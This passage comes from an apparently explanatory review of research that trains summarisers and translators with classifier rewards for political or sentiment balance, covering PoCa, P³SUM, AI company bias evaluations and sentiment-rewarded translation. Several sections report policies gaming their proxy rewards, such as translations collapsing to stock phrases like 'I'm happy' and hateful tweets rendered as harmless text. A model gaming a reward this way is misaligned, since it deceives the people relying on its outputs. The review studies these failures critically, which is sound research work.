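where p is the classifier's probability that the text so far is conservative. The reward is highest, at 0.69, when p is 0.5, and falls to 0.11 when p is 0.1 or 0.9. They averaged it over the most recent tokens, with less weight on older ones, and used KL to limit the drift from GPT-2's usual output. The target is 0.5 whatever the prompt, even if it begins "I am a republican". A continuation that gives this speaker typical Republican opinions therefore earns less than one that gives them no clear leaning.

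One measure of bias compares the classifier scores of texts from different kinds of prompt, such as prompts about men and women or about different states. The average difference fell from 1.31 to 0.34. A related measure, which compares the effects of openly liberal and openly conservative prompts, fell from 1.07 to 0.29. However, a model that wrote equally liberal text after every prompt would get a perfect score of zero on both measures.

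The 170 human raters noticed a smaller change. Their average bias rating fell from 4.72 to 4.25 on a seven-point scale, while readability rose from 4.33 to 4.93. Perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text's words are to a language model, roughly doubled from 28.7 to 62.5. Higher perplexity normally suggests worse writing, but the model used to measure it was trained on GPT-2's original output, so the rise may only show that the new text was different.

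### One author's opinion

If a summary of the column scored 0.5, readers would think the columnist had no firm view. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *P³SUM*, argue that a news summary should preserve the author's perspective, not neutralise it. They used a classifier to label 500 articles and their summaries as left, centre or right. Across six summarisation models, the summary's label differed from the article's in more than half of cases, and about a quarter of the summaries shifted to a partisan extreme.

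Human-written reference summaries also changed the label, in 57% of cases in the CNN/DailyMail dataset and 61% in XSum. Some of these changes may be classifier errors, since the classifier learned from American political news, while XSum's references are one-sentence summaries of BBC stories.

P³SUM steers a diffusion language model as it generates text, rather than training a policy with a reward. The model starts from random noise and refines a whole summary over 1,000 steps. At each step the classifier scores the draft, and the gradient of that score pushes the draft towards the article's label. The system can compute this gradient directly because the draft consists of continuous numbers until the end.

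P³SUM's summaries kept the article's label in 54–55% of cases on three datasets. The best competing systems kept it in 54%, 49% and 53%, so P³SUM's advantage ranged from under one percentage point to nearly seven. Without the classifier's guidance, P³SUM's rates were 34%, 40% and 52%. Guidance helped, but almost half of the summaries still changed label, even though the same classifier guided and scored them.

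Generated text can preserve an author's view in neutral wording. "The columnist argues that the tax should go because it hurts small shops" reports a conservative opinion without endorsing it. But a classifier may well score that sentence as conservative because of the opinion it contains. Rewarding a score of 0.5 would then penalise an accurate report, and the policy could raise its reward by weakening the columnist's argument.

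### Stances that one number cannot express

Suppose one columnist wants low taxes and legal drugs, and another wants high taxes and strict drug laws. On scales from 0 (liberal) to 1 (conservative), the first scores 0.9 on economics and 0.1 on social issues, and the second scores 0.1 and 0.9. Averaging each columnist's two scores gives both of them 0.5, the same as a columnist who is moderate about everything.

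*Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) evaluates language models in several languages with the Political Compass Test, whose separate economic and social scales distinguish the two columnists. But they can't represent someone who is liberal on drugs and conservative on abortion, since both are social issues. American categories also don't carry over easily to other countries, as Liu, Feng and colleagues acknowledge. For a column about one policy, a better score would measure support for that policy.

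### How AI companies define even-handedness

A chatbot often gets a slanted question instead of a document to summarise, and matching the question's stance would then be a fault. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists "user escalation", in which the model mirrors and amplifies the user's slant, as one of five kinds of bias. The others are dismissing the user's view, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than another without being asked to, and refusing political questions without a valid reason. OpenAI tested its models on about 500 questions, with five versions for each of 100 topics, ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative, and used GPT-5 to grade the answers. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier models. OpenAI describes the evaluation as a way to test and train models, but doesn't describe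 a training reward based on it.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) defines even-handedness as treating opposing views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. It compares a model's answers to pairs of requests from opposite sides, such as two requests for persuasive essays. Each essay can be one-sided if the essay for the other side is equally good. A summariser could pass a similar test by reporting a conservative column and a liberal column equally faithfully.

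Across 1,350 pairs, four of the six models tested scored between 94% and 97%, GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 scored 66%. The grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the six. Results can depend on the grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, as a grader, sometimes passed pairs in which one answer sounded neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

Anthropic says that since early 2024 it has used reinforcement learning to reward answers that better match written descriptions of character traits. One of these traits is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. The reward depends on how well an answer fits the descriptions and doesn't measure the difference between the input's stance and the output's.

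*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, May 2026) uses a reward for political balance with a numerical target. Phan and colleagues first had a model write a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer on each topic. During training, a judge model placed each new answer between these two on a scale from 1 to 5, and the reward was highest at the midpoint, 3. They multiplied this reward by one for helpfulness, so that noncommittal answers earned little. Other prompts in the same training run rewarded helpfulness alone. According to Phan and colleagues, rewarding only balance pushes a model towards hedging and refusal.

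Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on about 1,000 prompts and tested it on matched left and right topics, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. Qwen's score for using similar rhetoric on both sides rose from 21% to 62%, and its helpfulness score rose from 52% to 95%. The best of the other models tested, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47% and 88%. On Anthropic's paired requests, Qwen's even-handedness rose from 82% to 98%. Phan and colleagues also tried Anthropic's 2026 system prompt for even-handedness on Claude models. The prompt made the rhetoric more balanced but reduced helpfulness by about as much.

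The target depends on the anchors. If the left-leaning anchor is mild and the right-leaning one extreme, the midpoint shifts to the right, and training moves the policy toward that point as if it were balanced. Phan and colleagues also point out that the midpoint on an issue may not be the position most people would accept. As an alternative, they suggest targeting the preferences of a citizens' assembly, a randomly selected group of people who deliberate before recommending a public policy.

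## What did rewarding matched polarity achieve in opinion summaries?

In the main experiment with a reward for matched polarity, Lei and colleagues trained a summariser called PoCa (Polarity Calibration) in 2024. PoCa reduced the average polarity distance by about 14% on both product reviews and political news, while its summaries kept nearly all of their word overlap with human-written ones. However, the paper describes only one polarity classifier for each task, so the same classifier supplied the reward and measured the improvement.

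### How summarisers exaggerate the majority view

Lei and colleagues first examined summarisers built by other researchers. They used AmaSum, a dataset that pairs up to 100 Amazon reviews of a product with a human-written summary. For each product, they plotted the average polarity of the reviews against that of the summary, so a summary whose polarity matched the reviews would lie on the diagonal. Summaries by CopyCat, a model from 2020, were often far from the diagonal. Their average polarity distance was 0.29, compared with 0.14 for the human-written summaries, and they tended to be too positive.

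A summariser could produce this pattern by leaning towards praise regardless of the reviews, or by exaggerating the majority opinion. Both faults would make summaries of popular products too positive, but only the second would make summaries of widely disliked products too negative. Lei and colleagues call the fault amplification and report that uncalibrated models erred in both directions. But they suggest the cause is training text with too much praise in it, which better fits a general lean towards praise. They give no separate figures for disliked products, so it's unclear how much of the error is amplification.

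*Opinions Are Not Always Positive*, another 2024 paper on opinion summarisers, also describes a sentiment bias. Instead of adding a reward, one of its remedies uses a large language model to help construct a training set with a more even mix of sentiment.

AmaSum's human-written summaries come from professional review websites, and each one combines a verdict, a list of pros and a list of cons. This format calls for some criticism even of a product that customers love. The format may explain why the writers came closer to the customers' balance of praise and criticism, though Lei and colleagues suppose that the writers were consciously preserving it.

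### Two stages of training

PoCa started as flan-T5-large, a Google model with fewer than a billion parameters. In the first stage, Lei and colleagues trained it for ten passes through the data to predict the human-written summaries word by word. This produced what they call the base summariser. In the second stage they trained the base summariser further with the policy gradient, at a tenth of the first stage's initial learning rate. The reward for each generated summary was

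R = 1.0 · R_P + 0.5 · R_C + 0.2 · R_L

R_P is the negative of the polarity distance, R_C is a content reward, and R_L rewards grammatical language. A separate RoBERTa model produced each one.

| Reward model | Training data | Test result | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polarity (reviews) | Amazon reviews, positive or negative | F1 of 0.904 | 1.0 |
| Polarity (news) | AllSides articles, liberal or conservative | F1 of 0.886 | 1.0 |
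| Content | STS-B, pairs of texts with human ratings of similarity | Correlation of 0.911 with the ratings | 0.5 |
| Language | CoLA, sentences labelled grammatical or not | Accuracy of 0.850 | 0.2 |

The test results are good, but the tests were easier than the tasks in PoCa. STS-B contains pairs of sentences, whereas the content model had to compare a summary with all of a product's reviews joined together. RoBERTa normally takes at most 512 tokens at a time, far fewer than a hundred reviews contain, and the paper doesn't explain how the rest of the text was included in the comparison. A model given only the first few reviews could not reward a summary for including a complaint from the sixtieth.

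The paper's stated objective has no KL penalty, although the small learning rate would have slowed any movement away from the base summariser. Li and colleagues, who reimplemented the method in 2025, report that the original implementation had a second loss, which raised the probability of the human-written summary. This loss would have pulled the policy towards human-written text throughout reinforcement learning. It also favours the words that ROUGE counts, so the content reward may not be the only reason PoCa's ROUGE scores stayed stable.

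### Results on reviews and news

Lei and colleagues tested PoCa on 200 products, 50 each from electronics, home and kitchen, shoes, and sports. For politics, they used 307 sets of three articles from NeuS, a news collection built for neutral summarisation. They report two measures of the polarity gap between input and output. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average gap. The root mean squared error (RMSE) gives more weight to large gaps because it squares them before averaging.

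| Product reviews (AmaSum) | RMSE | MAE | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written summaries | 0.1794 | 0.1409 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.2005 | 0.1749 | 23.06 |
| Base summariser | 0.2154 | 0.1782 | 29.23 |
| PoCa | 0.1824 | 0.1533 | 28.44 |

| Political news (NeuS) | RMSE | MAE | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written summaries | 0.1984 | 0.1517 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.2626 | 0.2133 | 42.35 |
| Base summariser | 0.2162 | 0.1613 | 43.83 |
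| PoCa | 0.1834 | 0.1389 | 43.68 |

On reviews, reinforcement learning closed about two-thirds of the gap in MAE between the base summariser and the human writers, and more than nine-tenths of the gap in RMSE. The two figures differ because PoCa's errors varied less in size than the human writers' did. On news, PoCa's summaries came closer to the articles' average stance than the human-written ones. This comparison favours PoCa, because the experts who wrote those summaries aimed for neutral wording and had no reason to match a classifier's average.

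The improvement in polarity distance was statistically significant on both datasets, while the change in ROUGE was not. The summaries may still have become slightly worse, since all four versions of ROUGE in the paper fell slightly on reviews, though they barely changed on news.

The comparison shows only how GPT-4 behaved by default, because the prompt for reviews, "Please summarize the following customer reviews text", did not mention balance. GPT-4's low ROUGE score on reviews is also partly due to style, since the base summariser had trained on thousands of words of verdicts, pros and cons and GPT-4 had seen none.

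A version of Hercules (2023) that builds summaries from sentences copied from the reviews did almost as well as PoCa on polarity without any reward for it. Its MAE on reviews was 0.1556, against PoCa's 0.1533, but its ROUGE-1 was much lower, at 22.89.

### The hiking boots

In the hiking boots example mentioned earlier, the reviews had an average polarity of 0.7225. The base summariser wrote only praise, and its summary scored 0.9825. PoCa wrote four sentences of praise and a fifth about blisters. Its summary scored 0.7687, which cut the polarity distance from 0.26 to 0.05. A human rater judged the first summary far too positive and the second very close to the reviews.

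ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) erred in the other direction, with a score of 0.5598. Its summary listed rubber that came unglued after three weeks, slippery laces, a stiff upper, worn tread and failing stitching. If those complaints were in the reviews, PoCa's summary left out most of what a buyer would want to know about the boots' durability. Its one mild complaint was enough to bring the average close to the target.

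The example also shows how much the score depends on punctuation. If PoCa's four sentences of praise scored 0.96 each and the complaint scored 0, their mean would be 0.768, almost exactly the reported figure. Joining two of the short sentences of praise would then lower the mean to 0.72, very close to the target, without changing any facts.

### Closer than people, with less of the content

Lei and colleagues also trained versions of the review summariser with fewer rewards, to find out what each one contributed.

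| Rewards used | RMSE | MAE | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base summariser) | 0.2154 | 0.1782 | 29.23 | 17.19 |
| Polarity | 0.1545 | 0.1247 | 25.24 | 15.71 |
| Polarity and content | 0.1839 | 0.1547 | 28.13 | 16.68 |
| Polarity, content and language | 0.1824 | 0.1533 | 28.44 | 16.96 |

With the polarity reward alone, the summariser matched the reviews' polarity more closely than the human writers, whose RMSE was 0.1794, but its ROUGE-1 fell by four points, about a seventh of its score. Polarity distance is a proxy for a fair summary, but people who write fair summaries don't minimise it. With space for only a few sentences, they pick what matters most to a buyer, whatever the resulting average polarity. The classifier also misreads some sentences. A policy can get below the human RMSE by choosing sentences for their polarity scores, which may make the summary worse.

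Some of the fall in ROUGE would have happened even if the summaries had become fairer. ROUGE compares them with human-written summaries, whose polarity also differs from that of the reviews. A policy that matches the reviews more closely has to depart from those human summaries, and its ROUGE score can drop if it adds a true complaint that the human writer left out. Lei and colleagues interpret the fall as lost content, which is plausible given its size. But they print no summaries from the polarity-only version, and their human raters didn't judge any, so there is no gold reward to show whether this was over-optimisation.

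Adding the content reward recovered 2.9 of the 4.0 lost points of ROUGE-1 but gave up about half of the improvement in RMSE. The obvious explanation is that the content reward penalised summaries that had drifted from the reviews. Another possible explanation is that the polarity reward is never above zero and the paper's policy gradient has no baseline. If the code followed the paper, every update in the polarity-only version made the sampled summary less likely, except when its polarity matched perfectly and its probability was left unchanged. Lowering the probability of one fluent summary does little to indicate which text should replace it.

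With the other rewards added, most totals would have been positive. A summary with a polarity distance of 0.15, a content score of 0.7 and a language score of 0.9 gets −0.15 + 0.35 + 0.18 = 0.38, so the update makes it more likely. Over enough samples this upward shift wouldn't matter, but in batches of 32 it might. Part of the recovery could have come from the higher overall reward. Training with the polarity reward plus a constant would test this, but the paper reports no such run.

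The language reward changed little. RMSE fell by 0.0015 and ROUGE-1 rose by 0.3, while ROUGE-2, which counts pairs of words, fell by 0.1. Lei and colleagues conclude that all three rewards are essential, but differences this small could easily be noise between training runs. They tested no version without the polarity reward, none with the language reward but not the content reward, and no weights other than 1.0, 0.5 and 0.2. When discussing limitations, they call for research into other configurations and designs of the reward models.

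### The same classifier as reward and judge

The MAE in these tables is the polarity reward with the minus sign removed, averaged over the test examples. A lower MAE therefore shows that the policy learned to raise its reward and that the improvement carried over to new products. It can't show whether the summaries became more balanced or the policy merely found wording that the classifier misjudges, because either would lower the MAE.

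A second scorer would help to tell these apart. Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025) used one for political summaries in *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*. Llama 3.1 8B wrote several candidates for each input, and a Qwen model picked the best for coverage and faithfulness. Their automatic measure of coverage used a different model, from Mistral, so that the selection wouldn't simply optimise the measure. This selection beat their prompting methods, and training on the chosen summaries with DPO improved the results further, most of all in faithfulness.

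Ri and colleagues also tested the measures, using 370 pairs of articles and summaries that they built from annotated political articles. For each pair, they knew which of the article's key points the summary included and which of the summary's claims were false. The version of ROUGE-L meant to capture coverage correlated at 0.47 with true coverage and almost not at all with faithfulness. A language model prompted to grade coverage reached 0.71. Product reviews may be different, but a steady ROUGE score is weak evidence that PoCa's summaries stayed faithful to the reviews.

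Lei and colleagues' human evaluation is therefore the best check on PoCa. Four annotators who specialised in language processing compared review summaries from five systems, without knowing which system wrote each one. They rated polarity from −2 (far too negative) to 2 (far too positive) and answered yes-or-no questions about four other qualities. Lei and colleagues then rescaled the answers to a range of 0 to 1.

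| System | Polarity error (lower is better) | No invented content | Not redundant | Fluent | Coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QT (copies sentences) | 0.425 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Hercules | 0.450 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| ChatGPT | 0.425 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Base summariser | 0.450 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| PoCa | 0.350 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

PoCa was best or tied for best in every column. But the paper doesn't give the number of summaries the annotators rated, and the scores suggest it was small. Every polarity score is a multiple of 0.025 and every other score is a multiple of 0.05, as 20 judgements per system would produce. If there were 20, PoCa produced 19 summaries without invented content and the base summariser produced 17, while PoCa's lead on polarity was four points of the rating scale in total. The paper doesn't report a significance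 test for these ratings or how often the annotators agreed.

The ratings also fit the classifier's scores poorly. The classifier scored Hercules as nearly as close to the reviews in polarity as PoCa, but the annotators rated it tied for last with the base summariser. (The paper doesn't say which version of Hercules they rated, but the systems were chosen for their low polarity distance, and the printed example reads like copied sentences.) With so few judgements, this mismatch could be chance. If it isn't, the polarity distance misses something that readers notice.

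None of the questions was about whether a summary had left out anything important. The boots summary, which included a single complaint about blisters, got full marks for content.

### A classifier of long articles judging short summaries

The political results rest on automatic scores alone, since the annotators rated only review summaries. The classifier is also hardest to trust for these results. Its training data came from the 34,737 articles that Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020) collected from 73 news outlets for *We Can Detect Your Bias*, with AllSides labels of left, centre or right. All but 3% of the articles had the same label as their outlet, so a classifier can do well by recognising the outlet's style and ignoring the argument.

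Baly and colleagues measured this effect by testing a BERT classifier on the same articles after training it on different outlets. Its F1 score was 80 when the training data included the outlets that published the test articles, and 36 when it didn't. In the second case, its accuracy was 37%, below the 42% it could have got by always guessing the most common label. Training methods designed to stop it from learning the outlet raised the F1 score only to 48.

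A generated summary has no outlet, so it resembles the harder case. Lei and colleagues report an F1 of 0.886 for their two-way classifier, but they don't say whether its test articles came from unfamiliar outlets, so the score may not reflect how well it handles that case. Summaries also differ in length from the articles in this dataset, which average 1,084 words according to Volf and Simko (2025) in *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts*. Volf and Simko surveyed the available stance classifiers and found that models trained on one kind of text do poorly on others.

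Another problem is that the PoCa classifier had no centre label, only liberal and conservative. Baly and colleagues labelled 28% of their articles as centrist. Every set of news articles included a centrist one that the classifier had to score. Each set also had a left and a right article, so the average would often have fallen near the middle of the scale. The policy would then have earned its reward by writing text that the classifier couldn't clearly label as liberal or conservative, and a short, unfamiliar kind of text might do that whatever its stance.

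### Later work

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the PoCa experiment with the original model and data. The closest is the policy-gradient baseline by Li and colleagues, which barely improved fairness on Llama 3.1 8B. Li and colleagues gave up on training Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B because it was still too unstable after they lowered the learning rate to a thousandth of the original.

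This is a poor result for the method, but the test changed several things at once. Li and colleagues' datasets had no human-written summaries, so they had to leave out the loss that had pulled PoCa towards them. They also trained offline, on summaries generated in advance. One might expect the instability if the missing loss had acted like a KL penalty, though nobody has tested this directly.

Other researchers have mostly used different methods. *REFER* (Huang, Fayek and Zhang, 2025) changed only the prompt, framing the opinions as frequencies because people reason better about counts than about proportions. The summaries became fairer, especially with larger models. Lei returned to the NeuS articles in *Multi-document Summarization through Multi-document Event Relation Graph Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), which gives the summariser a table of the events in the articles, marking those described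 with moral judgement, and a second table of how the events relate. *Multilingual Sentiment-Aware Text Summarization* (Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning, but it altered the KL penalty and did not reward matched polarity.

The underlying problem persists in models newer than those PoCa was meant to improve. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, tested 13 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on sets of left, centre and right news articles. The summaries gave too little space to centrist views and too much to partisan ones, and the largest model in a family was not necessarily the fairest. Prompts that asked for fairness helped on some measures, but none brought the summaries' sentiment towards the people and organisations in a story much closer to that of the sources. The evidence on partisan balance has a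 familiar weakness, because the study used a classifier trained on Baly's full-length articles to score summaries and even single sentences.

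## What happens when sentiment is rewarded but meaning is not?

When polarity was the only reward, the summaries from Lei and colleagues' model shared fewer words with human-written ones, but that doesn't prove they got worse. Translation is a better test because a translation should keep everything in the source, and researchers can check its meaning against a human translation. In a 2019 experiment that rewarded only sentiment, the policy ended up translating positive tweets as "I'm happy", whatever they were about.

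### Translating for a classifier

Tebbifakhr, Bentivogli and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Translation for Machines*, wanted to classify German and Italian tweets as positive or negative. Ready-made classifiers often cover only a few languages, so the researchers translated the tweets into English and ran an English classifier on the translations. Because machine translation often loses sentiment, they then used the classifier to train the translation system further.

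The policy was a Transformer already trained on several million sentence pairs. Its reward was the classifier's probability for the tweet's true label, so the reward did not depend on the tweet's subject. The training set had only 583 tweets, or 772 after some negative tweets were repeated to balance the labels.

For each tweet, the policy sampled five complete translations. The classifier scored them all, and the update used only the highest-scoring one. For comparison, Tebbifakhr and colleagues ran the plain policy gradient, which samples one translation and uses it whatever its score. The table gives the English classifier's F1 score on 2,173 test tweets.

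| Text given to the English classifier | German tweets | Italian tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Starting system's translations | 83.2 | 81.6 |
| After training with one sample | 83.7 | 82.8 |
| After training with the best of five | 84.4 | 84.5 |
| Human-written English versions | 85.1 | 85.1 |

Training with the best of five closed the gap between the starting system and human-written English by 63% for German and 83% for Italian. It also beat classifiers that took the original tweets as input, which scored 74.4 and 75.6 after training on the same 772 examples.

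The outputs were useless as translations, though. The starting systems had BLEU scores of about 30 and 29, but after training with the best of five the score was close to zero. Positive tweets became "It's good!", "I'm happy" or "I'm grateful", and negative ones became "it is not good!" or "I'm sorry". Such short outputs would score poorly on BLEU whatever their content. If the references average fifteen words and the outputs three, the brevity penalty multiplies the score by e^(1 − 15/3), or 0.018. But judging by the examples, the outputs had almost certainly lost the content of the tweets too.

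Tebbifakhr and colleagues had accepted this risk from the start, because their translations were meant for a machine that needed only the sentiment. They wanted to emphasise it "even at the expense of human-quality standards". The policy's choice between "I'm happy" and "I'm sorry" still depended on the tweet, so the policy had in effect become a sentiment classifier with a handful of phrases as its labels. A travel site that translated its guests' reviews this way might produce "It is not good!" from "The street was noisy all night".

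### One sample or the best of five

With one sample per tweet, the same reward and tweets produced better translations, raising BLEU by 0.83 for German and 1.37 for Italian. The average reward stayed flat during training for Italian and fell slightly for German, so the policy wasn't learning much about sentiment. Tebbifakhr and colleagues suggest that it mainly benefited from training on tweets, which are very different from the parliamentary debates and Wikipedia text it had trained on before.

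The update rule fits that explanation. The reward lies between 0 and 1 and the published objective has no baseline, so every update makes the sampled translation more likely. If most reasonable translations get a fairly high reward, the policy is more or less training on its own translations of tweets.

Choosing the best of five makes the update depend on which translation ranks first. Suppose a faithful translation of a positive tweet scores 0.80, "I'm happy" scores 0.99, and the policy generates "I'm happy" 1% of the time. With one sample, 99% of updates go to faithful translations, and an update for "I'm happy" is only 1.24 times as strong. With five samples, "I'm happy" ranks first whenever it appears, so it receives 4.9% of updates (1 − 0.99⁵).

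If the policy then wrote the phrase at that rate, it would win 22% of the next round, 72% of the one after, and more than 99% of the fourth. Under the one-sample rule, its share after four such rounds would be 2.3%. Real training moves in smaller steps, but the example shows how much faster the phrase spreads with five samples. The five-sample figures would be the same if the faithful translation scored 0.98, because the highest-scoring sample gets the whole update however small its lead.

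The stock phrase "I'm happy" also suits every positive tweet in the training set, while a faithful translation suits only one. Updates from hundreds of tweets can therefore all make that phrase more likely.

The reward favours the same text in both versions, and selecting among five samples only helped the policy find that text sooner. The rise in BLEU with one sample therefore doesn't show that the reward was safe. Longer or more effective training might have led to the same stock phrases.

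### Stock phrases beyond sentiment

The collapse also happens in tasks other than sentiment. Tebbifakhr, Negri and Turchi (2020), in *Automatic Translation for Multiple NLP tasks*, used the method to help classifiers recognise news topics and hate speech as well. Stories about companies usually came out as "The company." and positive tweets as "I'm very happy."

They also describe how the policy gets stuck. Once it assigns one translation a high probability, all five samples are likely to be that translation. It is selected again, the update makes it even more likely, and alternatives rarely appear. To get more varied samples, they used dropout during sampling, switching off random parts of the network. This raised the F1 score for news topics from 88.4 to 89.9 in Spanish and from 76.9 to 81.9 in Italian.

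On Spanish hate speech, however, the score fell from 64.24 to 35.73. The English classifier favoured "non-hateful" so strongly that most translations of hateful tweets received almost no reward, and a reward of zero produces no update. The policy learned only from the non-hateful tweets and began to write harmless text for every input. Labelling every tweet in the test set non-hateful, when 278 were non-hateful and 222 hateful, gives an average F1 of exactly 35.73.

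Tebbifakhr and colleagues fixed this by subtracting the average reward of the five samples from the winner's reward and adding 0.1. A winner that scores 0.30 when the average is 0.10 gets 0.30, while one that scores 0.99 when the average is 0.97 gets only 0.12. Difficult tweets therefore have more influence on the policy. The F1 score rose to 78.33, but the new reward still didn't measure content, so it did not encourage more faithful translation.

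A classifier can do better on worse translations, even when the translation system is trained without reinforcement learning. In *Machine-oriented NMT Adaptation for Zero-shot NLP tasks* (2020), Tebbifakhr, Negri and Turchi translated Spanish news into English and classified the translations by topic. The classifier's F1 was 84.2 with the system that had the best BLEU score, 32.0, and 85.9 with a system that scored 26.2.

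### A smaller loss from Hindi to English

Kumari, Ekbal and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforced NMT for Sentiment and Content Preservation in Low-resource Scenario*, tried to preserve both sentiment and meaning. They collected Hindi and English versions of about 9,000 sentences on Indian tourist attractions, roughly a third of them from Tripadvisor reviews, and had three annotators label each as positive, neutral or negative. They used 6,000 of the sentences for reinforcement learning.

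Their reward was the harmonic mean of the classifier's probability for the true label and the sentence-level BLEU score against the human translation. The harmonic mean is low if either score is low, so "I'm happy" would get a low reward. A critic supplied the baseline. For comparison, they built their own version of the sentiment-only, best-of-five method.

| System | BLEU | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting system | 19.99 | 88.51 |
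| Continued supervised training | 26.88 | 89.68 |
| Sentiment only, best of five | 16.70 | 91.19 |
| Sentiment and BLEU, with critic | 24.56 | 91.99 |
| Human translations | – | 94.03 |

The sentiment-only method again improved classification and damaged the translations, but BLEU fell by only about a sixth. The combined reward improved both scores. Much of its gain in BLEU probably came from the human translations, which the sentiment-only method never used. Continued supervised training on the same translations scored 2.3 points higher on BLEU than the combined reward, but 2.3 points lower on F1.

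The sentiment-only and combined systems also differ in their training algorithm. A closer comparison is with a sentiment-only policy that had a critic and took one sample at a time. Its F1 was 92.17, against 91.99 for the combined reward, a difference of about two sentences in a test set of 1,134. Adding BLEU to the reward therefore didn't improve sentiment, and any benefit would have to be in preserving meaning. Kumari and colleagues don't report a test BLEU score for this sentiment-only policy, so the size of that benefit is unknown.

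The starting system's translations also tended to be more neutral than the human ones, a systematic shift called sentiment drift. The classifier labelled 34.0% of the system's translations neutral, compared with 30.9% of the human translations. Best-of-five training removed the drift but slightly overcorrected, with 30.3% of translations labelled neutral and 36.6% positive, compared with 35.4% positive for the human translations.

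### Why didn't the Hindi system collapse?

The most likely reason is that Kumari and colleagues trained their policy less. They limited reinforcement learning to 10 passes through the data, whereas Tebbifakhr, Negri and Turchi had used 50 in their work on several tasks. Best-of-five training on what appears to be the same collection of Italian tweets raised F1 from 51.9 to 70.3 in the earlier study, but only from 53.2 to 57.9 in the later one. The comparison is rough because the studies average F1 differently and used different networks, but it suggests that Kumari and colleagues' policy moved much less towards the text its classifier favoured.

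The data may have helped too. A third of the Hindi sentences were neutral, and many of those stated plain facts, such as the year a fort was built. A faithful translation of such a fact already looks neutral to the classifier, so replacing it with a stock phrase would earn little extra reward. The classifier was also trained on 900 tourism sentences, while the 2019 classifier was trained on 1.6 million tweets, many of which may have resembled "I'm happy". Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

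Neither group's data can show what happens to mixed opinions. The German tweets were either positive or negative, and Kumari and colleagues excluded sentences that expressed both. If a hotel review praises the breakfast but complains about the street, a translation could earn a high reward by dropping whichever opinion disagrees with the label.

### The ablation and the error analysis

For their ablation, Kumari and colleagues used a critic to train three policies that differed only in whether the reward was sentiment, BLEU or both. They tracked each policy over ten passes through the data. The single rewards mainly improved the score they targeted, and the combined reward improved both scores more consistently. Rewarding BLEU alone did not raise F1. The upward trends were less clear without the critic.

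These results appear only as curves, measured on the 900 development sentences. The classifier had trained on the human translations of those same sentences, so it may have recognised wording close to those translations. This makes the F1 curves less reliable than the test scores.

The error analysis compared the combined reward with BLEU alone and didn't include a sentiment-only policy. An evaluator looked at sentences that the classifier labelled correctly from one system's translation but not from the other's. One reviewer had called the people at a temple "helpful and caring". The BLEU-only policy translated this as "helpful and careless", and the combined policy as "helpful and care". Another reviewer had found a temple "hugely depressing", which became "very fruitfully" with BLEU alone and "very disappointing" with the combined reward.

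BLEU penalises "careless" as one word that doesn't match the reference, no more heavily than a wrong preposition. The evaluator thought the gains in BLEU might come mostly from function words such as "the" and "of", which would explain why sentiment didn't improve too.

The combined reward also produced serious errors. "Great experience. never miss it" became "the excellent experience. it is not going", which the classifier labelled negative. A sentence about buses and taxis to a place called Tattapani became one about a bus and taxi "for the water". The classifier correctly labelled this neutral, so it counted as a success for sentiment even though the destination was lost.

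The evaluator's examples are limited evidence because of how they were chosen. Picking sentences the classifier got right for one system and wrong for the other makes the first system look better at sentiment. Kumari and colleagues examined cases in both directions, but they don't say how many there were in each.

### A follow-up that barely moved the policy

A second study from the same year tested whether the order of training examples matters. Kumari, Chennabasavraj and colleagues (2021), in *Sentiment Preservation in Review Translation using Curriculum-based Re-inforcement Framework*, translated English product reviews into Hindi, and French restaurant reviews into English. They used the combined reward to score the starting system's translation of each training sentence, then trained on the sentences from highest score to lowest. This ordering, from easy to hard examples, is called curriculum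 learning.

| System | English–Hindi BLEU | English–Hindi F1 | French–English BLEU | French–English F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting system | 27.87 | 73.14 | 25.02 | 75.31 |
| Sentiment only, best of five | 28.01 | 73.42 | 24.99 | 75.33 |
| Sentiment only, with critic | 27.97 | 73.12 | 25.04 | 75.43 |
| BLEU only, one sample, no critic | 27.75 | 73.12 | 25.15 | 75.65 |
| BLEU only, with critic | 28.14 | 72.77 | 25.14 | 75.35 |
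| Combined, with critic | 28.13 | 73.29 | 25.18 | 75.39 |
| Combined, with critic and curriculum | 28.18 | 73.22 | 25.26 | 75.38 |

The full method improved on the starting systems by 0.31 and 0.24 BLEU points, and by 0.08 and 0.07 F1 points. Kumari and colleagues report that these gains are statistically significant, but the changes in F1 amount to only one or two test sentences. The curriculum added less than 0.1 BLEU points and slightly lowered F1. The best F1 in French came from a policy whose reward ignored sentiment, which suggests that differences of this size are mostly noise.

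Best-of-five training with only a sentiment reward left BLEU almost unchanged here. One reason, as Kumari and colleagues point out, is that their starting systems had already learned from reviews, whereas the 2019 system had never trained on tweets. The reinforcement learning even reused sentences from the supervised training set. The learning rates were also only a tenth (Hindi) and a hundredth (French) of the rate in the earlier Hindi–English study. All the policies stayed close to their starting points, so this experiment can't show whether the sentiment-only reward would be safe with stronger training.

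### Emotion in translations by language models

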